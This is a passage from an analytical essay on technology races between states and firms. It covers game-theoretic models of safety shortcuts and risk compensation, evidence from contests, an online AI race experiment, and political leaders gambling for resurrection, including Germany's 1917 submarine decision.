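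Full deployment is now better for the leader because it usually ends the race before the laggard can act. The laggard gets a turn 75% of the time if both states deploy level 1 versions, but only 5% of the time if the leader deploys its level 2 version. The leader accepts a 16% risk of causing a disaster itself, partly to keep its rival from causing one and partly to avoid losing.

Total risk can therefore rise by more than the laggard's own attempts would add. In this example, nearly all of the danger comes from the leader's deployment, which the laggard's willingness to deploy provoked. A record of which state caused an accident could fail to show the laggard's effect on the race.

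### When a safer technology raises total risk

Making a technology safer can make states more willing to deploy it. This is *risk compensation*, in which people do more of an activity, or take less care, when it becomes safer. The table below uses the same example and varies only the chance that a full deployment causes a disaster. The totals again come from solving the model for a race that starts with a gap.

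| Disaster risk of each full deployment (δ0) | Total disaster risk at e = 0.3 | Total disaster risk at e = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 3.7% | 23.5% |
| 19% | 9.6% | 20.3% |
| 16% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| 6% | 6.4% | 6.4% |

At an enmity of 0.3 and a deployment risk of 22%, neither state deploys while there is a gap, and if the laggard catches up, both deploy only partially. If safety research cuts the deployment risk to 19%, the leader deploys partially from the start, and both states would deploy fully in a tie. At 16%, both deploy fully from the start. The total risk is then more than four times what it was at 22%, even though a full deployment is less dangerous, because the states deploy fully instead of waiting or deploying partially.

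Further improvements then reduce the total risk, because the states are already deploying their strongest versions and can't become more reckless. But in this example full deployment can't become safer than partial deployment, which has a 5% risk, so the total never falls back to 3.7% unless partial deployment also becomes safer.

At an enmity of 0.6, the same safety improvements reduce the total risk at every step. Rivals this hostile would have deployed their strongest versions even at a 22% risk, so safety research makes their choices less dangerous without changing them. Safety research is more likely to raise the total risk between milder rivals, because they become less cautious as the technology gets safer.

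Stafford and colleagues prove a version of this result for ties in their Proposition 1, provided that partial deployment is safe enough and level 1 performance is in a middle range. As full deployment becomes riskier, the total disaster risk rises up to a threshold, then drops to a constant lower level because the states switch to partial deployment. They also calculated results for gaps and found the same pattern over a wide range of values.

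Stafford and colleagues use autonomous weapons as their main practical example. They note that major military powers had held back from fielding fully autonomous weapons for fear of civilian deaths or accidental escalation. A modest gain in reliability might persuade governments to field them while the risk was still substantial. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share safety work on such weapons until it removes most of the danger, or work first on making a less powerful alternative safer.

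The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* addresses the same question for AI. In its scenario, researchers find a cheap way to align many, but not all, AI systems and share it with every relevant company and government. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical safety research alone may not be enough, though it adds that such research can reduce risk in several other ways.

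Different kinds of safety progress can have opposite effects on restraint. In the model of pacing described earlier, Fudenberg and Koh find that a lower hazard at every level of capability makes restraint harder to sustain, which resembles risk compensation. But faster progress in safety knowledge makes it easier, because a firm that keeps to the safe pace gives up less growth. So research that raises the level of capability people can use safely may encourage restraint, while research that only makes reckless choices less dangerous may not.

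### Private risks, more racers and no safe level

Stafford and colleagues change three features of the model and find that its main results still hold. In one version, the risk is private, so a disaster harms only the state that causes it. The leader then no longer has to deploy early to prevent a disaster by the laggard, but both states can still gain by trading safety for a better chance of winning. A capable laggard may therefore take a shortcut even though it alone would suffer the harm.

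When enmity or level 1 performance is fairly low, the safest three-state race has one leader and two laggards, because the laggards wait. When both are high, the safest race is a three-way tie. In between, it can be a race with two leaders and one laggard. Stafford and colleagues also suspect that more racers would weaken restraint among tied states, since each would have a smaller chance of being the first to master the technology.

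The last variation removes the assumption that level 3 is safe, so full deployment is as dangerous there as at the lower levels. A large gap is then riskier than a small gap or a tie if enmity and level 1 performance are both high, but safer than both if either enmity or level 1 performance is low. This supports the view that a capable laggard can still be dangerous when the leader has moved further ahead.

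The comparison between gaps and ties can also hold outside the conditions of Proposition 2. If even partial deployment is dangerous enough, tied states both wait, so a tie carries no risk, while a gap carries either some risk or none. If partial and full deployment are both fairly safe, the states may deploy fully whatever their positions. A tie can still be safer when enmity and performance are high, because it makes victory or full mastery more likely to come before a disaster.

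### Which assumptions matter

In the model, both states have the same fixed chance of advancing their research, and neither can raise it by spending more. If a laggard could catch up by working harder, it would have more reason to wait instead of taking the shortcut. If the leader could use its resources to pull away, the laggard would have less chance of winning safely, which might make it deploy sooner or give up.

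A state might also deploy early to end an expensive race. Stafford and colleagues expect this to be rare, because governments can't easily turn general resources into research and usually have other ways to seek an advantage. They think shortcuts and effort would peak around the point where a laggard was about to drop out. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always speeds up the expected arrival of artificial general intelligence, but can raise or lower the risk of disaster when it comes. Letting states choose their effort could therefore push the result either way.

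The model also leaves out copying and theft, whose effect depends on what the laggard copies. In the third row of the first table, the laggard deploys and the total risk is about 41%. If copying raised its chance of catching up from 1% per period to 7%, it would wait instead, and the total risk would fall to about 7%. But if a state in the last row stole a design that raised its performance from 0.12 to 0.14 without learning how to use it safely, it would start deploying, and the total risk would rise from about 8% to 41%. A leader that expected its secrets to leak might also deploy sooner, while it still had an advantage. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a bargain in which the leader shares other discoveries if the laggard gives up one dangerous technology.

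Another assumption is that losing is always better than a disaster, so enmity stays below 1. Higher values would lead to more shortcuts. At an enmity of 1, even the weak laggard with a 1% chance of winning would deploy, and the far side of the hump would disappear. A worse disaster would lead to fewer shortcuts. If a disaster is ten times as bad as losing, enmity is 0.1, and nobody in the first table deploys before mastering the technology.

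As in the earlier rule, a risk that exists whatever a state does cancels out of its decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a race in which the whole catastrophic loss cancels out this way, however large it is. A laggard that believed the leader would cause the same disaster anyway would also ignore that loss, and it would take more shortcuts than Stafford and colleagues predict.

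The model also treats each state as a single player with one set of interests. A political leader whose career is at stake would have higher enmity, which would lead to more shortcuts. Officials who hid bad test results would also increase shortcuts, while officials, firms or legislators with the power to block a risky deployment would reduce them.

The model's states also have no memory, since they choose based only on current knowledge levels. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, a rival's unsafe choice in the previous round was the most reliable predictor that a player would choose unsafe development. If states could remember, recklessness could therefore spread from one to the other. But memory could also support restraint, as in one of Fudenberg and Koh's results, where both firms hold back because each knows that deviating would lead to permanent racing.

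Finally, a race can have more than one equilibrium, and Stafford and colleagues compare only the least dangerous ones. In the second example, with an enmity of 0.3 and a 22% risk from each full deployment, tied states can settle on either partial deployment, for a total risk of 8.7%, or full deployment, for a total risk of 23%. Full deployment is stable because neither state wants to use a weaker version while its rival uses the strongest. If the states expect full deployment in a tie, the risk from a gap rises too, but only from 3.7% to 10%. Comparing only the least dangerous equilibria therefore makes a close race look safer than it may be in this example.

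If the model is right, other countries could reduce the danger by helping a reckless laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Helping the laggard could backfire if the two states then failed to settle on the safer choice. Stafford and colleagues warn against drawing general advice from these results. They suggest that reducing enmity may work better, because in their model doing so never raises the lowest level of risk the rivals can achieve.

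## How people and firms behave when they are behind in a contest

The models of racing states assume that competitors weigh their chances correctly. Studies of athletes, companies and volunteers in experiments show what competitors actually do when they trail, and researchers can observe these choices far more often than a state's. Economists who study contests expect two responses. One is *variance-seeking*, which means choosing the option with the wider spread of outcomes because only an unusually good outcome would change one's rank. The other is *discouragement*, which means that a competitor far behind cuts its effort or leaves the race. A laggard can do both at once by spending less while trying a method with less predictable results, and it can do either without cutting safety.

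### Why a laggard wants a wider spread

Suppose a competitor expects to finish two units behind the leader, and its actual result follows a bell curve around that expectation with a standard deviation of one unit. To overtake the leader, it must do more than two standard deviations better than expected, which happens about 2.3% of the time. If it switches to a method with the same average result but a standard deviation of two units, it needs to do only one standard deviation better, which happens about 15.9% of the time. The wider spread also makes terrible results more likely, but when only first place is rewarded, finishing six units behind is no worse than finishing two behind.

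The same spread in results hurts the leader. If a leader two units ahead adopted the more variable method, its chance of losing would rise from 2.3% to 15.9%.

A laggard would even accept a worse average to get the wider spread. If the wilder method set it back by another unit on average, it would still overtake 6.7% of the time, nearly three times as often as with the careful method. But the value of a wider spread depends on the size of the gap:

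| Expected gap | Chance of overtaking, standard deviation 1 | Chance of overtaking, standard deviation 2 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 15.0 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 13.6 |
| 4 | Almost 0 | 2.3% | 2.3 |
| 6 | Almost 0 | 0.1% | 0.1 |

The gain from a wider spread peaks at a gap of about 1.4 units. A level competitor gains nothing and one six units behind gains almost nothing, so the calculation produces a hump like the one in Stafford and colleagues' model. It doesn't require the laggard to enjoy danger or to respond to losses in any special way, such as the one prospect theory in psychology proposes.

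In some economic models of research races, competitors take more risk when they are behind. *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which the leader chooses a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Anderson and Cabral, 2004) isolates the effect of risk by letting competitors change how variable their progress is, but not its average. Patient competitors then play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. This model has no final prize. Instead, competitors earn money throughout the race, and how much they earn depends on how far ahead or behind they are. Their earnings have a lower limit, so a competitor near that limit can't lose much more.

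### Why a laggard may give up

A wider spread is useful only to a competitor that stays in the race, and staying in costs money. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows how a tiny lead can drive a rival out. Two firms seek the same patent, and a firm's chance of discovery at any moment depends on how long it has been doing research. The patent is valuable enough to pay for one firm's research, but not for two firms that both continue until the end. The firm that started earlier will always have more experience, so it will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival. The later firm knows it would have to quit then, so it quits at once to save money, even if its chance of making the discovery first is almost as good as the leader's.

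The laggard may stay if it has a way to jump ahead. In one version of the model, the research has two stages, and a firm with less experience might still complete the first stage sooner. In another, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, so the laggard can catch up before the leader responds. As the delay shrinks to zero, the laggard again quits immediately. Secrecy can therefore keep a laggard in a race it would otherwise leave.

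Other models predict that the follower will reduce its effort instead of dropping out completely. In Harris and Vickers's *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the leader makes more effort than the follower, and effort rises as the gap closes. Grossman and Shapiro's *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987) reaches the same result for a two-stage patent race. Kassab and Xie (2025) found similar behavior in laboratory patent races with varied starting positions. Average effort was highest among tied players, lower among leaders and lowest among followers.

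Lower effort and riskier methods can go together. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* (1987), the follower invests less than the leader but is more likely than the leader to choose the riskier of two lines of research that take the same effort on average.

*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models both variance-seeking and discouragement. Two competitors must keep spending to stay in a race, and at every moment each chooses between a safe method, which advances it at a steady speed, and a risky one, whose results vary. The leader has a constant chance of making the winning breakthrough. The follower uses the risky method, however poor its average return, until it falls too far behind and drops out.

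Solving Liu's equations for an example shows how far behind the follower falls before it drops out. Suppose the safe method gains one unit a year, and the risky method gains the same on average, with an annual standard deviation of one unit. The leader makes the breakthrough at a rate of 0.45 a year, and both competitors discount the future at 5% a year. If the leader's expected winnings per year are twice the annual cost of competing, the follower drops out when it is 0.83 units behind. If they are ten times the cost, it keeps using the risky method until it is 2.3 units behind. Doubling the risky method's standard deviation doubles both distances. The follower therefore keeps taking risks from further behind when the prize is bigger or the risky method is more variable.

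In Liu's model, the leader sometimes gambles too, when the follower is close to dropping out. It does so if the risky method is somewhat better than the safe one on average, but not by enough to be worth its risk without a rival. A lucky result at that point would end the contest, and the leader is far enough ahead that an unlucky one would do it little harm.

Two assumptions make the follower especially reckless. The first is that the safe method advances both competitors at the same speed, so a careful follower can never close the gap. A follower that could catch up safely, for example by copying the leader, would have less reason to gamble. The second is that the loser gets nothing, as in a patent race. A state that comes second in a military or industrial technology can usually still use what it has built, so it has a reason to continue when a firm chasing a patent would stop.

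### A gamble on progress is not always a gamble on safety

In Liu's model, the risky method at worst leaves its user further behind, and it can't injure anyone. A competitor can therefore seek variance without taking a shortcut, and vice versa.

A laboratory that bets on an untried design and tests it thoroughly makes its progress more variable, because the design may turn out to be excellent or useless. If the design fails, the laboratory has wasted time and money. By contrast, a laboratory that skips a three-month safety test on a familiar design gains three months for certain. Its progress is no more variable than before, but an accident is more likely. Releasing an untried design without testing it makes progress more variable and also makes an accident more likely.

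A method with more variable results raises a laggard's extra chance of winning (v − w in the earlier rule for shortcuts). It raises the added chance of disaster (d) only if it is also more dangerous, which depends on the technology. Evidence that laggards like long shots therefore doesn't by itself show that they neglect safety.

*Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) analyses why a laggard may also choose an unusual method because the leader isn't using it. Suppose the leader's approach has a 60% chance of working. If the laggard uses the same approach, it will work for both or for neither, and the leader will get there first. If the laggard instead tries an unrelated approach with only a 30% chance of working, it has a 12% chance of being the only one to succeed (0.3 × 0.4). The laggard accepts the less promising approach because it can win only when the leader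 fails, but on average it then falls further behind.

Taking a chance on a different approach from the leader's could make a laggard safer or less safe. The laggard may avoid a hidden flaw in the leader's approach. But precautions the leader developed for its own approach may not work on the laggard's, so the laggard would have to develop new ones while short of time.

### Athletes, fund managers and disk-drive makers

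Weightlifting offers a good test of variance-seeking because athletes declare the weight they will try to lift before each attempt. Each competitor gets three attempts at each of two types of lift, and only the heaviest successful lift of each type counts. Attempting a heavier weight brings a larger reward if the lift succeeds but a greater chance of failure.

*Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) studied 3,763 weightlifters at Olympic Games and World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Its most detailed comparison follows each athlete within a single competition as their rank changes, which removes differences between athletes in strength, training and temperament. This is like following one state as it falls behind or catches up while its institutions stay the same.

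Weightlifters announced heavier weights when they were trailing, but the effect peaked at sixth place and then shrank. By about seventeenth place, they took no more risk than when they were first. In the simpler estimates, being sixth instead of first added between 0.65 and 0.89 kg to the announced weight. When Genakos and Pagliero corrected for the effect of earlier attempts on both rank and the next announcement, the increase was at least 1.8 kg, or half the usual increase from one attempt to the next.

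Athletes seem to have responded to what they could win. The two largest jumps in risk-taking from one rank to the next were between first and second place (0.40 kg) and between third and fourth (0.24 kg), where a medal is at stake.

Leaders also performed worse. An athlete was at least 10% more likely to lift a given weight when in sixth place than when in first, which Genakos and Pagliero attribute to pressure at the top. If the same is true in other contests, a leader could fail more often without choosing to take more risk.

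These results are strong evidence that competitors take more risk when they are close behind their rivals, and that this tendency weakens further down the ranking. They provide little evidence about how competitors treat the risk of disaster, because a failed lift uses up only one attempt and harms nobody else, and the athlete can often make up for it a few minutes later.

Fund managers take risks with other people's money, which makes them somewhat like a government whose citizens would bear much of the harm. Genakos and Pagliero cite two studies from the 1990s, by Brown, Harlow and Starks and by Chevalier and Ellison, in which mutual funds with relatively poor results at midyear increased the volatility of their investments. Genakos and Pagliero also cite evidence that losing football teams are more likely to make a risky substitution.

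Competitors who are behind do not always take more risk. *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking, and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* examines professional teams that began a two-stage contest from unequal positions. Theory predicted that trailing teams would take more risk in the final stage because they had nothing to lose, and that leading teams would try harder and sabotage their rivals. The data supported none of these predictions, even though the teams had clear incentives. According to Fernández Domingos and Han, people in earlier laboratory tournaments often took more risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took everything, but their behaviour also varied with the rules, their gender and whether they had won or lost before.

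Evidence from companies complicates the case for discouragement. Makers of computer disk drives competed for decades to store more data in the same space, and the firm with the densest drive could take customers from the others. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that firms trailing the leader innovated more. *Differentiation, Variation, and Selection* similarly reports that, over the industry's history, the technological leader in one year was less likely to innovate the next year than the firms right behind it. Laggards also survived longer than one would expect in a winner-take-all race.

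Disk-drive makers just behind the leader innovated the most, which is the opposite of what the patent-race models predict. This is probably because a patent race ends when someone wins, whereas disk-drive makers could lose one round, keep selling drives and try again. The leader also had less to gain from a new product that would replace its own best seller, an argument the economist Jennifer Reinganum had made in the 1980s. A forum post, *Is AI like disk drives?*, discusses whether the rewards for innovation in AI could produce the same pattern. If so, companies just behind the leader would try hardest to innovate. But the disk-drive studies measured how often firms improved their products, which can increase without any reduction in testing.

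### The AI race experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment comes closer to the question because its players chose explicitly between speed and safety. The researchers recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the study. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. Each person played a company competing with another for "technological supremacy".

Each Unsafe choice moved a player one and a half steps, while a Safe choice moved them one. An Unsafe choice also paid 1.4 more experimental currency units than a Safe one, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

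The more often players chose Unsafe, the higher their own risk of a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. A player who always chose Unsafe faced a risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Someone in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time faced a risk of 30%. Players could see both competitors' positions, earnings and accumulated risk throughout.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. Their other failed prediction was about players' willingness to gamble, which the researchers measured beforehand with a choice of lotteries.

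The result about falling behind is exploratory and needs confirmation, because researchers who look for many patterns in the same data will sometimes find one by chance. The estimates also depend on what both players did in the previous round. The table shows how each step ahead changed the log-odds of choosing Unsafe. A negative number means players were more likely to choose Unsafe when they were behind. The figures below the top row are sums of coefficients that Fernández Domingos and Han report.

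| Choices in the previous round | Estimate that accounts for the player's first choice in the race | Estimate that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Both players Safe | −0.296 (p = 0.048) | −0.238 (p = 0.113) |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 | −0.037 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.170 | +0.210 |
| Both players Unsafe | +0.205 | +0.249 |

If the estimate of −0.296 is right, a player with a 58% chance of choosing Unsafe when level would have about a 65% chance when one step behind. But this applies only after both players have chosen Safe. After choosing Unsafe themselves, players were more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. Players chose Unsafe 58% of the time overall, so this reversed pattern probably applies to more than half of their decisions.

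Simpler regressions that estimate a single effect of position for all situations also give positive estimates (0.106 and 0.065), but neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. A positive estimate doesn't prove that being ahead makes people reckless, because Unsafe choices move a player forward. People inclined to choose Unsafe therefore tend to end up in front, which would push the estimate upwards even if falling behind encouraged risk-taking.

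The rival's last move was a better predictor in the main regressions. For a player who was about level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were roughly 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. But this result depends on the method. In a separate, preplanned analysis, the player's own last move was the strongest predictor, while the rival's last move (p = 0.057) and position (p = 0.064) both narrowly missed statistical significance.

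Position and the rival's behaviour are also hard to separate in this design. Both players started level, and an Unsafe choice always gained half a step more than a Safe one. A player could therefore be one step behind only if the rival had chosen Unsafe two more times than they had. Someone who then switched to Unsafe might have been afraid of losing, or copying or punishing a reckless rival. Assigning people to start ahead or behind, as Kassab and Xie did, would help tell these motives apart.

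### Players who expected to lose paid nothing for recklessness

Another reason for caution is that only players who won or tied in the experiment could suffer a setback, and players were told this in the instructions. A player who was sure to lose could therefore choose Unsafe in every round and collect the extra 1.4 units each time without risk.

In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, each additional Unsafe choice raised the chance of a setback by 6.7 percentage points. A careful player who was sure to win would have about 109 units to lose, so the choice would cost about 7 units on average and gain 1.4. The same choice cost trailing players nothing, so they could have made it more often even without any hope of catching up. If that was the reason, position should matter less in the group with a maximum risk of 10%, where an additional Unsafe choice would cost the winner only about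 1.2 units. The published regressions don't test for that difference.

Fernández Domingos and Han note that, with a maximum risk of 90%, deliberately staying behind is safer than winning. It could also earn a player more. Two players who always chose Unsafe would tie and expect about 6.8 units each. A player who chose Safe once and Unsafe from then on would finish half a step behind an always-Unsafe rival, avoid the setback and expect about 16.6 units.

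In the experiment, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a loser's recklessness did no harm. But in Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard has to consider the disaster its own shortcut could cause, even if it expects to lose. The players furthest behind in the experiment didn't face that risk, so the results can't show whether they would have accepted it.

Losing was also nearly as bad as a setback. A careful player in a nine-round race would end with about 109 units after winning, 9 after losing and none after a setback. That corresponds to an enmity of about 0.92. At that level, the rule favours a shortcut even if it raises the risk of disaster by much more than it raises the chance of winning. A state that considered a shared disaster far worse than losing would have a lower enmity and more reason to be careful. Apart from the effect of position, the experiment's conditions favoured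 risk-taking, so its 58% rate of Unsafe choices does not indicate how often governments would take shortcuts.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence that trailing states would risk a disaster that could also destroy them. It is better evidence that unsafe behaviour can spread between rivals, although that finding was also exploratory and came from people with only a few pounds at stake. Fernández Domingos and Han say direct evidence on the subject is limited, and their own study, published in July 2026, still needs independent replication. A stronger version would assign starting positions at random and make an accident hurt both players, regardless of who caused it or who was ahead. It could also vary how much worse the accident was than losing.

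Simulation games could add features that this experiment lacks, such as negotiation and disagreement within a team. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on one such game, Intelligence Rising. To measure the effect of falling behind, researchers would need to put the same players in leading and trailing positions and record which precautions they skipped in each. Even then, the players would know that nobody could be harmed.

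## Political leaders who gamble to save themselves

Unlike the volunteers in the AI race experiment, who decided only for themselves, a political leader decides for a country and may lose office, freedom or life after a defeat that the country could withstand. *Gambling for resurrection* means taking a bad bet because only success would save the decision-maker from ruin. A government that does this could take a safety shortcut even when the country would be better off losing the race.

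### Why judging by results can prolong a war

Downs and Rocke (1994) used the idea in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* to explain why governments continue wars they are losing. Citizens usually know much less than the executive about whether a war is a good idea, so they decide whether to keep the executive based on how the war turns out. The threat of removal discourages reckless wars, but it also means citizens sometimes remove an executive who made the best possible decision and had bad luck.

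The threat of removal can backfire once a war is going badly. Suppose the country would lose 10 units by stopping now, while fighting on gives a 20% chance of losing nothing and an 80% chance of losing 30. The average loss from fighting on is 24 units, so well-informed citizens would stop. But if they remove any executive who ends a war at a loss, the executive is removed whether the country loses 10 units or 30, and only fighting on offers a chance, 20%, of staying in office. Citizens could promise to forgive an executive who stops, but that would weaken the deterrent against starting reckless wars.

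Citizens don't have to be ignorant for this to happen. In Goemans and Fey's *Risky but Rational* (2008), everyone knows how the war is going, and political leaders still gamble because their supporters can't credibly promise to spare them after a defeat. Let x be the share of the disputed prize that a country expects to get, from 0 to 1. The political leader needs the support of at least half of a group of n people, and each of them gives it with probability x. The chance of staying in office is then approximately

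**Φ(√n × (x − 1/2)),**

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance from the average into a probability. This chance rises steeply around x = 1/2 and is nearly flat elsewhere. The table shows what that does to a political leader's choices when n is 200. The bet in the last column raises or lowers the country's share by 0.2 with equal probability, so it leaves the average unchanged.

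| Expected share | Chance of staying in office without a bet | Chance of staying in office with the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 92% | 54% |

A political leader wants the bet when losing but avoids it when winning. Leaders seek variance as competitors for first place do, but their target is the result that keeps them in office. The best possible bet for the leader in the first row is even more extreme. It gives the country a 65% chance of a share of about 0.62 and a 35% chance of getting nothing, and it raises the leader's chance of staying in office to 62%.

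The rival can sometimes prevent the gamble by offering better terms. Suppose the winning side's political leader needs half the prize to stay in office and the losing side's political leader needs 40%. A settlement can then keep both in office, and in the model the winning side offers one. If the losing side's political leader instead needs two-thirds, no division keeps both in office, and the winning side lets the losing side gamble.

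### Germany's submarine decision in 1917

Goemans and Fey apply their model to Germany's decision on 9 January 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, which meant sinking merchant ships without warning, including those of neutral countries. By then, Germany's political and military leaders expected to lose a long war. The generals hoped submarines would cut off enough of Britain's shipping to force it to negotiate, but they also expected the attacks to bring the United States into the war. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg had called the plan an all-or-nothing gamble with Germany's existence at stake.

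Germany had used submarines this way in February 1915 and March 1916, and had backed down both times after neutral countries protested and threatened to retaliate. The danger of American intervention was already clear. But by the end of 1916 the offensive at Verdun had failed and Germany's enemies had rejected its peace proposal, so the Chancellor had no other plan to offer. When he asked what would happen if the admirals were wrong, they asked in return where Germany would be by autumn without the submarines. In April 1917 President Wilson asked Congress to declare war.

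This is good evidence that a government turned to a riskier strategy as its prospects worsened. It is harder to show that the rulers were saving themselves, because a German government that cared only about the country might also have gambled to avoid defeat. As evidence for the personal motive, Goemans and Fey point out that the ruling elite refused to offer political reforms and instead wanted to reward the population for its sacrifices with land and money from the enemy. Many of them believed that a peace without such gains would bring down the monarchy. British politicians had another way to keep their position, which was to extend the vote, and an act of 1918 more than doubled the electorate.

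Goemans and Fey chose this case to illustrate their model, and they acknowledge that it can't replace a test on many wars. The German gamble also differed from a safety shortcut because the submarines were already in service and the main danger was an enemy response rather than a failure of the technology.

### What happens to political leaders who fall

Leaders' temptation to gamble depends on what would happen to them if they lost office. In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) collected data on how political leaders lost office and what happened to them afterwards. About 8% of those who left in a regular way, such as after an election, suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 80% of those who left in an irregular way, typically through a coup.

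International conflict had little effect on the risk of regular removal, but a significant effect on the risk of irregular removal, such as by a coup. Goemans therefore argues that only political leaders who fear irregular removal have a reason to start a conflict to save themselves. This might explain why earlier studies, which treated every loss of office the same, found mixed support for the idea that troubled governments start wars to distract the public.

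Regime type affects these risks. In *Fighting for Survival* (2000), Goemans compared democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes, which are neither fully democratic nor repressive enough to control all opposition. Only leaders of mixed regimes were likely to lose power and suffer further punishment even after a modest defeat. A dictator could often survive a modest defeat through repression, and a democratic politician who lost office was usually safe from further punishment, so both still had something to protect by making peace. For the ruler of a mixed regime, a modest defeat was about as bad as a total one, so he had little more to lose by fighting on. Goemans's *War and Punishment* (2000) uses this argument to explain how the First World War ended, and his later paper applies it to Russia as well as Germany.

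Researchers disagree about which leaders have the most to fear from defeat. Bueno de Mesquita and Siverson, in *War and the Survival of Political Leaders* (1995), found that defeat endangered political leaders of every type. Alexandre Debs and Goemans later argued that the result of a war affects the survival of autocrats more than that of democrats. Sarah Croco's *Peace at What Price?* instead emphasises personal responsibility. Leaders who had helped take their country into a war were much more likely to be punished for failing to win it than successors who inherited it. By analogy, a political leader who launched a technology programme and promised victory may have more to fear from its failure than a successor would.

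A safe place to go also makes losing office less frightening. Krcmaric (2018) describes in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* how exile was once a "golden parachute" for unpopular rulers. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines went to Hawaii, and Idi Amin of Uganda to a villa in Saudi Arabia. In 2011, Muammar Gaddafi of Libya instead fought to the death, even though several states had offered him sanctuary. Krcmaric notes that some commentators blamed the threat of international prosecution, which can make such offers hard to trust. Two rulers in equally bad positions may therefore choose differently if only one of them has a safe way out.

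### One person's stakes in a technology race

The rule for shortcuts, (v − w)e > d(1 − e), also applies to one person's stakes. At an enmity of 0.6, the distant laggard in the first section's table declined a shortcut that gave it a 3% chance of winning and added an 11% risk of disaster.

Now suppose that for the country's political leader, losing the race is 0.95 times as bad as a disaster. The left side of the rule becomes 0.03 × 0.95 = 0.0285 and the right side 0.11 × 0.05 = 0.0055, so the leader accepts the risk. If the country's own enmity is still 0.6, this choice lowers the country's expected payoff by 0.026. A leader with stakes this high therefore lacks the caution that Stafford and colleagues' model predicts for states far behind.

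Goemans's percentages give a rough idea of how someone could come to have such stakes. Suppose that a peaceful retirement is 0.3 times as bad for a political leader as a disaster, and that exile, prison or death is just as bad as a disaster. Suppose also that winning the race would guarantee staying in office. Private enmity then depends on how likely defeat is to end in removal, and on what kind of removal it would be:

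| If the state loses the race | Private enmity | Distant laggard's political leader |
|---|---|---|
| Certain regular removal | 0.36 | Declines |
| Certain irregular removal | 0.86 | Accepts |
| Even chance of irregular removal, otherwise stays | 0.43 | Declines |

I assumed the values for retirement and punishment for illustration, and Goemans's percentages describe political leaders in general, not just those who lost a technology race. Still, the last row shows that the result depends heavily on how closely the political leader's survival is tied to the race. Even if a coup would probably mean prison or death, the leader has too little reason to accept this shortcut if losing the race leads to a coup only half the time.

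For a political leader to gamble in this way, four things have to be true:

- losing the race would probably end the political leader's rule, and winning would probably save it;
- success would come soon enough to help;
- the political leader would escape the disaster, care little about it or face something almost as bad anyway;
- nobody else could block the decision.

A war meets these conditions more often than a technology race does. Citizens and soldiers can see that an army has lost, but few can tell which country's technology is ahead. A leader whose country is behind may be able to hide it or claim to be ahead, as Khrushchev did with Soviet missiles. Making such a claim takes less effort than a dangerous shortcut and works faster.

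Winning may not save a leader either. Goemans cites his earlier research with Giacomo Chiozza, which found that victory in war did not significantly lengthen leaders' time in office. Winston Churchill lost an election in 1945 after leading Britain through the Second World War, and George H. W. Bush lost one after winning the Gulf War, because voters cared about other things. A technological victory that most people notice only through its later effects would probably help a leader even less.

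The political leader may also lose office before the shortcut produces a victory. Suppose victory takes five years and the political leader has a 30% chance of losing power in each of them. The chance of still being in office at the end is about 17%, so a 3% chance of winning becomes about a 0.5% chance of winning while in office. The left side of the rule falls from 0.0285 to about 0.0048. If the accident could happen early in the project, the right side stays at 0.0055 and the political leader rejects the shortcut.

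Desperate rulers can also take quicker gambles than a research programme. In 1978, with the economy collapsing and parts of his army in revolt, Idi Amin sent troops into Tanzania. Goemans describes the invasion as mainly an attempt to deal with the threat from his own soldiers. Unlike a research programme, a war lets a ruler send potential plotters to the front.

Whether an accident would harm the political leader who took the risk depends on the technology. A leader who orders the early use of an unreliable weapon may be far from any accident. An AI system that escaped human control could threaten the leader along with everyone else, but that danger would do little to deter a leader who expected to die in a coup.

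A large technical project also needs the cooperation of many people, including engineers, budget officials and military commanders. Some of them may expect to keep their positions after the political leader has gone, and so may resist a gamble meant to save the leader. But people who resist a gamble sometimes give in. In Germany, Bethmann Hollweg opposed the submarine campaign for months, then gave way once the generals were united against him.

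Gambling for resurrection is therefore most likely late in a race, when a leader in serious danger can deploy a technology that already exists. A war could create these conditions, especially if the new technology might affect the war's outcome within months. In peacetime, a state can trail for years without any danger to its leader.

### Prospect theory as a rival explanation

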